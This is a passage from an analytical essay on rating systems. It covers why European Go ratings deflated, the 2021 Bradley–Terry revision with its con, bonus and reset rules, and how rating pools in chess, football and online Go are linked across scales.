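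The bonus depended on the number of games, not on how much time had passed or how much anyone had learned. In *Entry Grade* (2011), another forum discussion, Hiddema imagined an isolated group of 1 kyu players who hold a rated tournament among themselves every week. With five games per tournament and 50 tournaments a year, the formula would raise their average rating by about 52 points in the first year, even though no points come in from outside. If they played only one tournament a year, it would rise by one point. The players might improve by playing so much, as Hiddema noted, but the bonus would be the same if they did not.

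### Points from unequal con values

The federation's formula could create points even without ε. In one of the database's own examples, which sets ε to zero, a player rated 320 beats one rated 400. The value of *a* at 320 is 189, so the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (e^(80/189) + 1) = 0.396

The winner has a con of 104 and gains 104 × 0.604, or 63 points. The loser has a con of 100 and loses 100 × 0.604, or 60 points. Their new ratings are 383 and 340. Before rounding, their combined rating rises by 2.4 points.

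If the favourite had won, the player rated 320 would have lost 41.2 points and the favourite would have gained 39.6, so 1.6 points would have disappeared. In general, the total changes by the difference between the two con values multiplied by how much the weaker player's score exceeds the expected score. If the expected scores are accurate, the gains and losses cancel over many games. Unequal con values add points to the pool only when lower-rated players keep scoring better than expected, for example because they are improving.

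In this respect, con worked like FIDE's larger K-factor for juniors, but it depended on rating instead of age. It did little for a strong teenager whose con was already as low as a dan player's. The bonus ε, by contrast, would add 1.6 points to the same game whoever won.

### Starting from a declared rank

Newcomers started at the rating that corresponded to their declared rank. Someone who entered a first tournament as a 5 kyu, for example, began at 1600. If the declared rank was right, the newcomer brought the correct number of points into the pool from the first game.

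Many kyu players based their declared rank on informal handicap games at their clubs, and most of those games never reached the database. Other players had to follow a national association. In the Netherlands, a committee decided on promotions to dan ranks. As Hiddema described its rules, a candidate for 3 dan had to score about 50 percent against 3 dans in serious even games, and normally needed around 24 such games. The committee also looked for about 67 percent against 2 dans and 33 percent against 4 dans, and a very good result on one test could make up for a weaker one on another.

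The database also reset a player's rating if they entered a tournament at least two ranks above their highest previously declared rank. Before calculating the games, it set the rating to the new rank's value, so a 6 kyu who returned as a 4 kyu went straight to 1700. A reset from 1500 to 1700 added 200 points to the pool, as many as the bonus would give a player of that level in more than 500 games. Without the reset, the player would have had to take most of those points from opponents.

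The Australian association has a similar rule. It admits that the rule "makes the mathematical theory behind the scheme dubious" but thinks the resulting ratings are more reasonable. After a reset, a rating no longer summarises the player's results, but old results are a poor guide to the current strength of someone who has improved by five ranks since their last tournament.

The reset rule missed players who improved one rank at a time. A player who entered successive tournaments as 6 kyu, 5 kyu and 4 kyu never triggered a reset. In *Revised European go ratings*, De Vos describes resets as the remedy for fast improvers and ε as the remedy for slow ones.

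According to the British Go Association's *Working with EGD* (2017), the person who uploaded the results had to confirm each reset, usually after looking at the player's rating graph and tournament history. If the reset looked wrong, they were to stop and consult the organisers. The guide also advised fast improvers to enter exactly two ranks higher. Entering one rank higher brought no reset, and entering three higher wasted a chance for another reset later, because in the guide's account nobody could reset beyond 1 dan.

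A mistaken reset could also inflate the ratings of the player's opponents. Suppose a player of 6 kyu strength enters as a 4 kyu and loses. The opponents gain too much because they are credited with beating someone rated 1700, and they keep some of the 200 points that the reset added. The player also cannot get another reset by entering as a 4 kyu, because that is now the highest rank they have declared.

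Ratings could not be reset downward. A player who had entered at too high a rank, or had come back weaker after years away, could only lose the surplus points game by game. Overrated players therefore passed points to their opponents, while a reset could raise an underrated player's rating without taking points from anyone.

### The floor and the loss limit

The database reset any rating that fell below 100 to 100, and it entered anyone weaker than 20 kyu as a 20 kyu. It also limited a player's loss in one tournament to 100 points, to prevent large swings near the bottom of the list.

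Both rules added points. For example, a player rated 400, with a con of 100, would normally lose 50 points for each loss to an opponent with the same rating, or 250 points for five losses. The limit reduced the player's total loss to 100 points, but the five opponents still gained 250 between them, so 150 new points were created. The limit mattered much less for stronger players. Above a rating of about 1675, a player lost less than 100 points even after five losses to equally rated opponents.

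The floor had stranger effects in children's tournaments. A forum user called Schachus described a game in which a 20 kyu gives a 30 kyu nine stones and wins, as expected. The database counted both players as 20 kyu, so the formula treated the game as a win against an equal who had received nine stones. The winner gained about 115 points, more than a whole rank, while the loser was already at the floor and lost nothing. The federation's commission thought the floor distorted ratings up to about 17 kyu.

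### Handicap games

For a game with H handicap stones, the database reduced the rating gap by

100 × (H − 0.5)

A one-stone handicap counts for only 50 points because it just removes most of White's compensation for moving second, which is worth about half a move. Each further stone is a full extra move and counts for 100 points. Games with up to nine handicap stones counted in full, and games with more did not count.

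In the database's example, a player rated 1850 takes five stones against a 4 dan rated 2400. The stones offset 450 of the 550 points between them, which leaves a gap of 100. The calculation used 90 for *a*, the value at 2300, because the stones raise the weaker player's effective rating to about that level. The weaker player's expected score is then 0.248. If the weaker player wins, their rating rises by 25 points to 1875 and the 4 dan's falls by 11 to 2389.

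Under this formula, the usual handicap of one stone per rank slightly favours the stronger player. A player rated 1800 who takes three stones against a 1 dan is still 50 points behind and should win about 38 percent of games. With four stones, the weaker player becomes the favourite.

De Vos checked the formula against the games in the database. Almost 100,000 of them, more than a tenth, were handicap games. When the number of handicap stones matched the rating gap, each side won close to half the time. He was cautious about this result because large handicaps were rare and an error of half a stone would have been hard to see.

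The result is still surprising, because he had also found that the formula overestimated favourites in even games. He thinks declared ranks explain it. Newcomers and players whose ratings were reset kept adding ratings that were about right for handicaps, which offset much of the formula's error.

### Information from outside the games

Of these rules, only entry at a declared rank and the reset used information about a player from outside the rated games. The bonus, the con values, the floor and the loss limit only changed how many points a result was worth. The handicap adjustment is a partial exception because the number of stones comes from the game record, but their value of 100 points each comes from the rank system. Handicap games could therefore pull the spacing of the ratings towards the spacing of the ranks.

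A declared rank was not always independent of the rated games either. Since 2010, French players have had to enter tournaments at the rank their federation publishes, which it calculates with its own rating system. In the 2017 discussion, a French organiser passed on the example of a player who is 12 kyu on both lists and wins all five games in a tournament. The French system, which makes larger corrections after exceptional results, moves him to 9 kyu, and the European one moves him to 11 kyu. He then has to enter his next tournament as a 9 kyu, which triggers a European reset. That reset uses no outside information, only the French system's calculation from the same five wins.

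Schachus objected to using declared ranks as the standard. He argued that many players move up to 1 dan too early because they like to call themselves dan players. He also thought it circular to judge a rating system by how well it agrees with declared ranks, because a system that copied the ranks would get a perfect score. De Vos replied that if nobody can trust declared ranks, the rank system means little, and that the federation had promised a fixed relation between ratings and ranks.

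Schachus is right about the circularity, and the handicap games are a better test because their results could contradict the ranks. But they test only the differences in strength between players. If Europeans gradually became stricter about whom they call a 1 dan, newcomers of the same strength would declare lower ranks and bring fewer points into the system. Ratings would fall, but both sides could still win handicap games about equally often.

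## Why did European Go ratings deflate, and what did the 2021 revision change?

In 2017 Dave de Vos suspected that the ratings of mid-level dan players were falling by a few points a year. The manager of the European Go Database gave him its whole game history, about 12,000 tournaments and almost 900,000 games since 1996. De Vos wrote a program that reproduced the official ratings from these results. He then changed parts of the rating system, recalculated the ratings from all the games and compared the outcomes.

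The gap between ratings and declared ranks had grown. In 2012, when it was widest, players around the lowest dan ranks had ratings about 50 points too low for the ranks they declared, according to de Vos. The European Go Federation's rating commission later described a larger drop, in which a 2 dan in 2000 would be a 1 dan in 2020 without having got any weaker. That is a loss of about 5 points a year. The commission also noted that European grades seemed out of line with those in the United States and East Asia, but this is weaker evidence because those scales may have moved.

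### Favourites won too rarely

De Vos's main complaint was that favourites won much less often than the win-probability curve predicted, except near the two ends of the scale, at ratings of about 100 and 2700.

*Revised European go ratings* describes a British 4 dan, rated 2395 and usually the strongest player at local tournaments, who had noticed that it took about seven wins for every loss just to keep the same rating. The old formula does give a ratio of about 7 to 1 for games against a typical 2 dan. The formula adopted in 2021 gives just under 4 to 1.

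De Vos calculated the error's effect on a 1 dan with a rating of 2100 and a con of 24. Against opponents rated 2000, this player's expected score was 71 percent, but in the database such players won about 60 percent of these games. The player would therefore lose an average of 24 × 0.11 = 2.6 points per game. Against opponents rated 2200, the expected score was 26 percent and the actual score about 35 percent. De Vos counted this as a gain of 2.6 points per game, but a difference of 9 percentage points gives a gain of only 24 × 0.09 = 2.2 points.

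If the player met both opponents equally often, the gains and losses would cancel. But since 2003, players rated around 2000 had appeared in tournament games more often than players rated around 2200, in a ratio of about five to four. The average change per game was therefore

(5 × −2.6 + 4 × 2.6) / 9 = −0.29

At 25 games a year, de Vos put the loss at 6 points a year and 60 points in ten years. (Multiplying 0.29 by 25 actually gives 7.)

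He then compared this loss with the bonus term ε, which he put at 0.39 points per game. On these figures, the loss from the curve error used up three-quarters of the bonus, leaving only a quarter to offset players' improvement.

### Checking the sum

Under the formula published by the European Go Database, a 1 dan received only 0.19 points per game, which is half of de Vos's figure and too little to cover a loss of 0.29. When another forum user worked with the halved bonus in 2020, de Vos called the resulting estimates roughly correct.

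He also seems to have counted the bonus twice. Without ε, the old formula gives expected scores of 72.2 and 26.9 percent. Subtracting each player's share of ε, 0.8 percentage points, gives 71.4 and 26.1 percent, which round to his 71 and 26. So his loss of 0.29 points per game was apparently what remained after the bonus. With 9 percentage points instead of 11 for games against the stronger opponent, the remaining loss is about 0.5 points per game, or 13 points a year.

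That loss looks too high, because it would come to 130 points in ten years, while the gap between ratings and declared ranks never exceeded about 50. The calculation subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one changes the result substantially. If the true win rate against the weaker opponent were 61 percent instead of 60, the loss would shrink by 0.13 points per game.

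The 2021 curve gives a smoother estimate of the win rates because the commission fitted it to the whole scale. It puts the 1 dan's chances at 63.7 percent against the player rated 2000 and 35.2 percent against the player rated 2200. By these figures, the 1 dan lost about 0.25 points per game because of the curve error. The bonus gave back 0.19, leaving a net loss of about 0.05.

De Vos was therefore wrong that the bonus more than covered the curve error. He thought a quarter of the bonus was left to offset improvement, but the corrected figures leave none, which strengthens his case.

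Another forum user, Dave Sigaty, objected that the example followed only one of the three players. De Vos agreed that the example was not enough by itself, but pointed out that rerunning the whole database amounted to a simulation with real players and pairings.

Sigaty's question matters because the opponent, rated 2000 and with a higher con (27), gained slightly more from the curve error than the 1 dan lost. The error mainly narrowed the spread of ratings. De Vos expected ratings to contract towards 1700, the most common rating among opponents, which could explain why dan ratings fell. A shortage of points across the whole pool must have another cause, most obviously improving players.

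### Could misrated players explain the gap?

The forum user yoyoma objected to fitting the curve to all games. Improving players are underrated, so they win more often than the formula predicts even if the curve is correct. Yoyoma therefore wanted to use only games between players with accurate ratings.

De Vos answered that resets and ε already dealt with improvement. His answer addresses deflation but doesn't settle how to fit the curve.

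The objection came up again after the revision, in *New EGF algorithm implemented*, a discussion on the Online Go Server forum. One critic supposed that players who are 200 points behind win 20 percent of their games. If a fifth of those games were really between equals, the lower-rated players would win only 12.5 percent of the others. The critic guessed that about 20 percent of players between 4 kyu and 4 dan had ratings that were wrong by more than 150 points. The remedy would be to use only players with at least 20 rated games in the past year and a rating that had moved by no more than about 35 points.

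Someone who had worked on the analysis replied that most games are played by frequent players, whose ratings have settled. The proposed filter would also remove too many weak players, whose ratings naturally fluctuate, and too few strong ones.

The critic then simulated ordinary random errors in the ratings and found their effect negligible. Players with badly wrong ratings would still have an effect, but mostly in games with large rating gaps.

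A rough calculation supports the commission on the main point. If a fifth of all players had ratings 150 points out, as many too high as too low, a true win rate of 72 percent would appear as about 70 percent, but De Vos observed 60. Improving players distort the win rate more because their ratings are all too low. But even if every misrated underdog were a full rank stronger than the favourite, more than a quarter of the games would have to include such a player to lower the win rate from 72 percent to 60. In chess, Sonas still found a large shortfall after removing juniors and older players.

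So the old curve was almost certainly too steep, though the fitted one may be slightly too flat. The forum user Schachus had therefore suggested making it a little steeper than the data implied. De Vos preferred to use the curve only to predict results and to handle players' improvement with resets. If the fitted curve is too flat, it will slowly stretch the rating scale, which the old curve compressed.

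### Did the ratings fall or did the ranks rise?

De Vos measured deflation by comparing ratings with declared ranks, so he could have got the same result if players of the same strength had started declaring higher ranks. He admitted that he could not rule this out for the lower dan ranks between 1996 and 2012.

After 2012 the gap began to narrow. De Vos thought that dan players had started to declare the rank their rating gave them, instead of the one they had in handicap games. If he is right, declared ranks were no longer independent of ratings, so the narrowing doesn't show that ratings recovered.

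Schachus described how a wrong rank can spread. A player at his club had called himself 1 kyu for years, but his rating was around 1650, which is between 5 and 4 kyu. If a newcomer played him at the club, found that they were evenly matched and entered a first tournament as 1 kyu, the newcomer would start at 2000, which would add about 350 points too many to the pool.

He proposed fitting the curve, and perhaps con, to handicap games instead (*Revised European go ratings*). De Vos thought the database had too few handicap games. He had found that the handicaps in those games matched rating gaps, but only with a margin of error of about one stone.

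An error of one stone is 100 points, about as much as the commission estimated ratings had deflated over twenty years. Handicap games also couldn't have shown whether everyone's rating had fallen together.

De Vos's experiments with resets show how much the ratings depend on declared ranks. His 2017 version needed no bonus term because it allowed resets for smaller promotions than the official system did. When he gave everyone a full reset to the new rank, ratings in the middle dan ranks rose by about 30 points in 20 years relative to declared ranks. When he reset players only to the lower edge of the new rank, kyu ratings fell by about 30 points. He settled on full resets for kyu players and partial resets for dan players, with a gradual transition around a rating of 2100. For example, a 4 dan who moved up to 5 dan was reset to 2450 instead of 2500.

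### The commission's proposals

At the federation's 2019 annual meeting, the Belgian association asked for a lower rating floor, the Dutch for new parameters, and the British for downward resets to be allowed. The meeting set up a commission, whose members included de Vos and Cieplý, who designed the old system (*EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*).

A forum user asked whether the commission had considered a radically different method, such as whole-history rating, which re-estimates players' strengths over time from all their results. De Vos said it had not really done so. He thought neither this method nor Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, had a built-in way to deal with handicaps. Players would also no longer be able to calculate by hand how a game would change their rating.

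The European Go Federation published the commission's report in 2020. The report recommended a flatter win-probability curve, a larger bonus, smaller rating changes for weak players, and an end to the limit on how many points a player could lose in one tournament. It also proposed downward resets, made manually by an official, for players who had returned after years away or entered at the wrong rank.

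The rating floor caused the most disagreement. Some people who taught children wanted ratings for beginners. Others thought that results below 20 kyu were too random to give meaningful ratings, and that reaching 20 kyu was a good goal for a child. The commission agreed that a floor of 30 kyu would do no harm, but could not agree to go lower. De Vos, who ran a children's club, thought a seven-year-old beginner was about 40 kyu.

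In 2017 De Vos argued against relying on a bonus, comparing it to helping the poor by giving everyone in the country one euro. The commission nevertheless chose a larger bonus and kept the two-rank rule for resets. Looser resets would have depended on national associations, which have their own rules about declared ranks, and the commission considered unifying those rules outside its task.

### The formulas since 2021

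The programming library skillratings contains the formulas now in use and links to the database's own description of them. For a player with rating r, they are

con = ((3300 − r) / 200)^1.6

bonus = ln(1 + exp((2300 − r) / 80)) / 5

β = −7 ln(3300 − r)

The new rating is

r′ = r + con × (S − E) + bonus

where S is the actual score and E the expected score. The log-odds of a win are the difference between the two players' β values, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so E = 1 / (1 + exp(β₂ − β₁)), where β₁ belongs to the player and β₂ to the opponent.

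The commission called this a switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry, which puzzled some forum users because the two are mathematically equivalent in chess. De Vos explained that they match only if β rises linearly with the rating. In Go, β has to rise faster at higher ratings, because a 100-point gap gives the stronger player a better chance of winning at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

Because each player now has a single β, odds multiply correctly along a chain of players. The scale constant a becomes (3300 − r)/7, which is 171 for a 1 dan, compared with 100 in the old system. Chess uses 173.7, so a 100-point gap near 1 dan now gives nearly the same odds as in chess.

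The formulas also cap the scale at 3300, or 13 dan, where con falls to zero. De Vos took this to be roughly the level of perfect play, and estimated that a perfect player could give a top European five or six handicap stones.

The table compares the two systems. The win chances for the old one leave out ε.

| Rating | Rank | con, old | con, new | Chance against +100, old | Chance against +100, new | Bonus, old | Bonus, new |
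| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 kyu | 116 | 84 | 37.8% | 44.5% | 0.93 | 5.50 |
| 1000 | 11 kyu | 70 | 50 | 34.4% | 42.3% | 0.56 | 3.25 |
| 1600 | 5 kyu | 43 | 31 | 31.0% | 39.5% | 0.34 | 1.75 |
| 2100 | 1 dan | 24 | 18 | 26.9% | 35.2% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 2700 | 7 dan | 10 | 6 | 19.3% | 21.8% | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Suppose a player rated 2100 beats one rated 2200. In the old system, the winner's expected score was 0.261 after subtracting half of ε, so the winner gained

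24 × (1 − 0.261) = 17.7 points

Under the new formulas, con is 17.6, the expected score is 0.352 and the bonus is 0.52. The winner gains

17.6 × (1 − 0.352) + 0.52 = 11.9 points

The smaller con alone would reduce the gain by nearly 5 points. The flatter curve reduces it by another 1.5 points because the winner's expected score is higher.

The interim formulas in the 2020 report would have changed much less for this player. They set con to 0.13 × a, where a = (3200 − r)/6, which gives 23.8 for a 1 dan, almost exactly the old value. The aim was to make low ratings less volatile, and con for a 20 kyu would have fallen from 116 to 67. The final version reduced con by less than that for a 20 kyu, but by more than a quarter for a 1 dan.

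### How large should the bonus be?

De Vos called the right size of the bonus "a bit of a guess", because players' average improvement is hard to measure and probably differs between regions and over time. Before the change, he announced that the new bonus would be about 1 point per game at 3 kyu, 5 points at 15 kyu and 8 points at 30 kyu. The final formula gives 1.25, 4.25 and 8 points at those ranks.

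The bonus became about four and a half times what the published formula had given at 3 kyu, and nearly six times at 15 kyu. He described the new bonus as two to three times the existing one, which is true only if each player had been receiving the whole of ε.

De Vos calculated that the new bonus assumes a player with ten rated games a year improves by about 0.1 stones a year at 3 kyu and 0.5 at 15 kyu. This may be right on average, but he also thought that a large majority of tournament players had not improved for years, and those players get the same bonus.

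Suppose an 11 kyu has stopped improving and plays accurately rated opponents of the same strength. The bonus adds 3.25 points per game, so the player's rating rises until the points lost by scoring below expectation cancel the bonus. Under the new formulas, this happens when the rating is about 85 points too high, compared with about 5 points in the old system. For a 1 dan, the excess is now about 19 points. In a real pool, losses to improving opponents reduce the excess, but kyu ratings will inflate if the bonus is too large for the true rate of improvement.

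The bonus still depends on games played, not time passed. In September 2020, with many tournaments cancelled because of Covid, the forum user jlt worried that people would improve online and come back underrated. De Vos replied that a bonus for time passed could correct for this. After a rough calculation, jlt concluded that a year without tournaments would probably cause less than a tenth of a stone of drift.

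### Recalculating the past

The commission left the federation's annual meeting to decide whether to apply the new formulas to old games as well as future ones. If they applied only to future games, nobody's rating would change at once, but the commission expected the formulas to take several years to have a significant effect. If they applied to old games too, most ratings would rise, some by as much as a full rank. The rating of the commission's convenor, Toby Manning, for example, would rise from 2064 to 2150. The commission thought that including old games would be more accurate and bring European grades closer to those elsewhere, but called it a political decision.

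The federation recalculated past ratings. Its secretary, Lorenz Trippel, who also managed the database's ratings, told the national associations about the change on 5 April 2021 in an email that de Vos posted in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. Strong dan players' ratings barely changed. Players around 1 dan typically gained 60 to 100 points, and some kyu players gained up to 140, depending on how many games they had played. A 1 kyu player with 1992 points now had 2068 and could enter tournaments as a 1 dan.

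This pattern follows from the formulas, since the bonus is almost zero at the top of the scale and grows with each rank below it. The rise near 1 dan is about as large as the deflation the commission had described, but it doesn't confirm that estimate, because the commission chose the parameters to correct the deflation it believed had occurred.

The recalculation also had to use the ranks people declared at the time. Someone who started in 2015 may have chosen a rank by comparing themselves with dan players whose own ranks followed deflated ratings. The new formulas use that rank without adjusting it, so some of the old deflation may remain in the recalculated ratings.

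The rating floor moved from 20 kyu to 30 kyu (−900 points) at the same time. Trippel explained that beginners used to lose most of their games and stay at 20 kyu for a long time. He did not mention downward resets in his email.

### Do ratings now move too slowly?

The first complaint came within a day, from a Romanian player named Adin, who had once gained 109 points in a good tournament. The recalculated history showed a gain of only 59. Adin argued that most people play about two tournaments a year, so improving players would now stay underrated for longer and declining players would stay overrated.

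In *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, Adin also compared the old and new graphs of his own rating. The new graph showed him as a steady 1 kyu for about eight years and then a steady 1 dan for six. The old graph dipped almost to 4 kyu while health problems were affecting his play, and he found it more accurate and more exciting. De Vos replied that ratings exist to help organisers find suitable opponents, not to motivate players, and that much of the movement in the old graph could have been noise.

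De Vos pointed to the top players Ilja Shikshin and Artem Kachanovskyi, whose new ratings had kept up with their rapid rise. Adin answered that Shikshin had played 262 tournaments and Kachanovskyi almost 200. De Vos then found a young Romanian whose rating had kept up without resets, but that player had entered 29 tournaments in just over three years. We can't learn much from these cases about someone who plays twice a year.

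De Vos's answer for players who improve quickly between tournaments was to declare a higher rank and have their rating reset. Some associations restrict these resets. In France, a committee has to approve each one, and between 30 kyu and 11 kyu it considers only jumps of at least four ranks. Adin, however, feared that ratings that adjust slowly would give people an excuse to promote themselves. He had looked at special promotions in Romania and found that most of the promoted players proved overrated in the following years.

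Adin is right about single tournaments. A 1 dan who wins five games against equal opponents used to gain 61 points and now gains 47.

Over a longer period the difference can disappear. *New EGF algorithm implemented* considers a newcomer who enters at 1 kyu, with 2000 points, and scores 70 percent against opponents rated 2000. A simulation in the paper suggested that this player would need about 20 games to reach 2050, the boundary of 1 dan. Applying the formulas to the player's average result gives about 13 games under the new system and 14 under the old one. The old system made larger changes at first, but its steeper curve meant that the player's expected score soon approached 70 percent, so the gains shrank. The player's rating would have levelled off at about 2093, compared with about 2166 now.

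The smaller changes make rating graphs look smoother from one tournament to the next, but they have not made ratings more accurate in the long run, at least for this player. In the same simulation, the random error at a rating of 2000 had a standard deviation of 44 points, compared with about 38 under the old formulas. A smaller con reduces the noise from each game, but a flatter curve weakens the correction when a rating is wrong, so errors last longer.

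### Since the revision

The commission had asked to become permanent, partly to monitor the effects of the changes. An eight-member ratings commission, including de Vos, still existed in 2025. During the previous year it had looked into replacing the system with Glicko-2 but reached no conclusion, according to the European Go Federation's *Minutes of the 2025 Annual General Meeting* (2025). Its chairman had asked to step down, and none of its members attended the meeting.

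The minutes mention no test of whether ratings have held their level since 2021. Repeating De Vos's comparison of predicted and actual win rates on games played after the change would show whether the new curve fits results the commission could not have used to choose it. To see whether the bonus is too large, the federation could use Elo's check of tracking established adult players' ratings. If those ratings have risen steadily since April 2021, the federation has probably replaced deflation with inflation.

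## Can pools that rarely meet share one scale?

A European 1 dan and an American 1 dan hold the same Go rank, but their associations calculate ratings from separate sets of games. Neither set shows who would win if the two players met.

Suppose Ann and Ben play only each other, and Cleo and Dan play only each other. Ann and Cleo are both rated 1600, and Ben and Dan are both rated 1500. Adding 300 points to both Cleo's and Dan's ratings leaves the gap between them at 100, so Cleo's expected score against Dan stays at 0.64 and the ratings fit the results equally well. Likewise, if two pools of any size never play each other, adding a constant to every rating in one pool doesn't change the expected score for any game that has been played.

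### What a few games between pools can settle

Games between the pools give some information about the *offset*, the number of points that would make one pool's ratings comparable with the other's. Suppose the ratings within each pool are exactly right and n games between the pools all have the same expected score E. On the chess scale, the standard error of the offset is then

173.7 / √(n × E × (1 − E))

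| Games between pools | Standard error, even games | Standard error, favourite expected to score 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 110 | 183 |
| 100 | 35 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 18 |

Ten even games leave a 95 percent margin of error of more than 200 points either way. Draws would reduce these errors somewhat, but errors in the players' own ratings would add to them. If one traveller plays all 100 games and has a home rating that is 60 points too high, the offset will be off by about 60 points, and another 100 games by the same person won't correct it.

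Under Elo's sequential rule, the correction also has to spread through the home pool. Suppose 1,000 players are all rated 100 points too low, and ten of them play abroad until their ratings are right. Together they bring home 1,000 extra points, which raises the pool's average rating by one point. Their foreign opponents have lost 1,000 points in total.

### Linking through shared players

*Linking* uses players who have ratings in both pools to estimate how to convert one scale into the other. The simplest method is to subtract each shared player's rating on scale A from their rating on scale B and average the differences.

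Suppose there are 25 shared players, their B ratings are 180 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 120. The standard error of the offset is

120 / √25 = 24

The true offset is then probably between 130 and 230. Halving the error would take 100 shared players.

A conversion for one person is much less certain. A rating of 1500 on A converts to 1680 on B, but the differences between individuals still have a standard deviation of about 120, so a person's actual B rating could easily be anywhere from 1430 to 1930.

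An offset isn't enough if the points on the two scales are worth different amounts. Suppose the shared players average 1500 on A with a standard deviation of 300, and 1700 on B with a standard deviation of 240. A gap of 100 points on A then corresponds to about 80 on B, and the conversion is

B = 1700 + 0.8 × (A − 1500)

A player rated 2100 on A converts to 2180. Adding the average difference of 200 would have given 2300.

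An ordinary regression line is unsuitable for a conversion table, which has to work in both directions, because random errors in the ratings flatten the line. If the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.9, a regression of B on A has a slope of 0.72 and converts 2100 on A to 2132 on B. A regression of A on B, solved for B, converts the same rating to 2233. Either line can still be the right one for estimating an individual's rating in one direction.

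We can also estimate the stretch from results within each pool, without any shared players. If a 100-point favourite on scale A and an 80-point favourite on scale B both score 64 percent, the two gaps are equivalent. Finding the offset, however, always requires a connection between the pools.

The standard error of 24 is also reliable only if the shared players are typical. Suppose they are improving juniors who play every week in pool A but only twice a year in pool B. If their B ratings lag by 60 points, the conversion from A to B will be 60 points too low for everyone else. Using 100 such juniors would reduce the standard error to 12 but leave the bias at 60 points.

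### Chess federations that mostly play at home

FIDE treats all its rated players as one pool, but more than 80 percent of rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation, according to *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article by Ghita promoting his book on ratings. He used nearly 200,000 classical games between players from different federations to estimate how far off each federation's ratings were.

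For each game he compared the actual score with the expected one, giving more weight to evenly matched games because they carry more information. He then adjusted each federation's estimate for the federations its players had met, and repeated this until the estimates settled after five rounds. The adjusted estimates were better than the unadjusted ones at predicting games he had held back.

Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, Chinese players 100 and Uzbek players 96. Swiss and Austrian players both performed 64 points below theirs. On these figures, a Vietnamese player would score about 72 percent against an Austrian with the same rating.

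The correction affects some federations more than others. Many Asian players travel to Serbia, which Ghita attributes to visa-free entry and low costs. Serbian players performed 101 points below their ratings against Indians, 127 below against Turks and 171 below against Mongolians. They performed only 8 points below their ratings against Germans, over roughly 300 games. The standard error for that many games is up to 20 points, so the true gap could well be zero.

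These estimates describe the players who travel, who may not be typical of their federations. Ghita also found that players under 18 were gaining rating points while those over 50 were losing the most. A federation that mainly sends juniors abroad would therefore look underrated even if its adults had accurate ratings. If FIDE added 101 points to every Vietnamese rating, it might correct the juniors' ratings but overrate a forty-year-old who plays only in Hanoi. Restricting the comparison to players aged 20 to 38, as Sonas did when he studied deflation, would help separate the effect of age from differences between federations.

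### Football leagues that inflate on their own

The problem is more extreme in football. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) uses about 1.2 million club matches from 252 leagues in 166 countries. Less than 3 percent of the matches were international, and only those show how the countries compare in strength.

Their model estimates a separate starting level for each league from results. When they gave every club the same starting rating instead, forecasting error, measured by log loss, rose by only 0.0005 for domestic matches but by 0.044 for international ones. The international increase is about as large as the model's whole advantage over ordinary Elo in those matches. A league's ratings can therefore be far too high or too low relative to other leagues with almost no effect on forecasts of its own matches.

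Promotion and relegation can slowly shift a league's rating level. Promoted clubs tend to get stronger because their budgets grow, while relegated clubs tend to weaken, so it makes sense to adjust their ratings between seasons. An earlier version of the model estimated the adjustments for promotion and relegation separately for each league. In some leagues, promoted clubs gained more points than relegated clubs lost.

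Suppose three clubs are promoted and gain 50 points each, while three are relegated and lose 30 each. The two divisions together gain 60 points. With 40 clubs, that is 1.5 points per club per season, or about 37 over 25 seasons. Domestic matches can't correct the rise because they only move points between the country's own clubs. International matches can correct it, but an isolated country plays too few of them.

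In the new version, a promoted club gains as many points as a relegated club loses. The amount is different for each country and averages 38 points. If equal numbers of clubs are promoted and relegated, the total number of points stays the same.

Clubs that arrive from outside the data, usually from a third division, start 90 points above the average rating of the clubs that left, because a club's rating tends to be too low when it is relegated. This adds points to the league. Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried taking the same number of points from the clubs that stayed, but the forecasts got worse, including those for international matches. They consider the remaining inflation small and relevant only to isolated leagues. In those leagues, though, it may not be small. If an 18-club league replaces two clubs a year this way, the rule adds an average of 10 points per club each season.

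Some leagues have no usable link to the others. In the last three seasons, clubs in six of 250 leagues, including the first divisions of Bermuda and Yemen, played no matches against clubs from other leagues, and none were promoted or relegated. Shelopugin and Sirotkin left these leagues out of their published table. They also left out both Russian divisions, because Russian clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022. Promotion still links the two Russian divisions to each other, but not to leagues in other countries.

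The model caps the starting level at 1400 for countries with fewer than 30 international matches, while the average for all active clubs is 1500. The cap is a reasonable guess, since isolated leagues are usually weak, but the matches can't confirm it.

The league levels were checked by fitting the model to seasons before 2021 and comparing its forecasts with later international matches. Across the 142 leagues with at least 20 such matches, the average gap between actual and expected scores was 0.042 per match, compared with about 0.040 from chance alone.

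This is encouraging, but the test is weak for leagues with few matches. With 20 matches, the noise is about 0.10 per match, roughly the effect of a 100-point rating error. Japanese clubs, with 181 matches, scored 0.111 per match more than expected, so their ratings were probably about 100 points too low. The reason is unknown. Saudi clubs also did better than expected after they began signing star players in 2023, and Ukrainian clubs did worse after many players left the country in 2022. The ratings are late to reflect such sudden changes because a league's overall rating level changes only when its clubs play abroad.

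### Aligning a Go server with two federations

The Online Go Server (OGS) tried to link its ranks to both the European and American scales, which disagreed. According to OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021), a European rank was about 1.5 stones stronger than the same American rank. OGS aimed for the middle, projecting that its own 1 dan would be about 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one.

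OGS converts ratings into ranks with the formula

rank = 23.15 × ln(rating / 525)

OGS numbers its ranks from 0 for 30 kyu to 30 for 1 dan, which corresponds to a rating of about 1918. Moving up one rank requires a rating 4.4 percent higher, which is about 55 points more at 10 kyu and 85 more at 1 dan. Unlike the European federation, OGS left the ratings unchanged and let the number of points per rank vary.

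OGS based the spacing of its ranks and their overall level on different evidence. For the spacing, it ran simulations on its whole history of games to find a formula that made one rank worth one handicap stone throughout the scale. Under the new formula, Black won about 43.3 percent of handicap games across most ranks, close to the 42 to 43 percent that OGS gives for one-stone handicap games in Europe.

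Handicap games on OGS can't show how its players compare with Europeans. To set the overall level of its ranks, OGS therefore relied on people who had ranks in more than one system, and asked its users to report theirs. One user replied that they had not played in an American tournament for some time and chose their own rank based on their OGS results, so that rank added no outside information.

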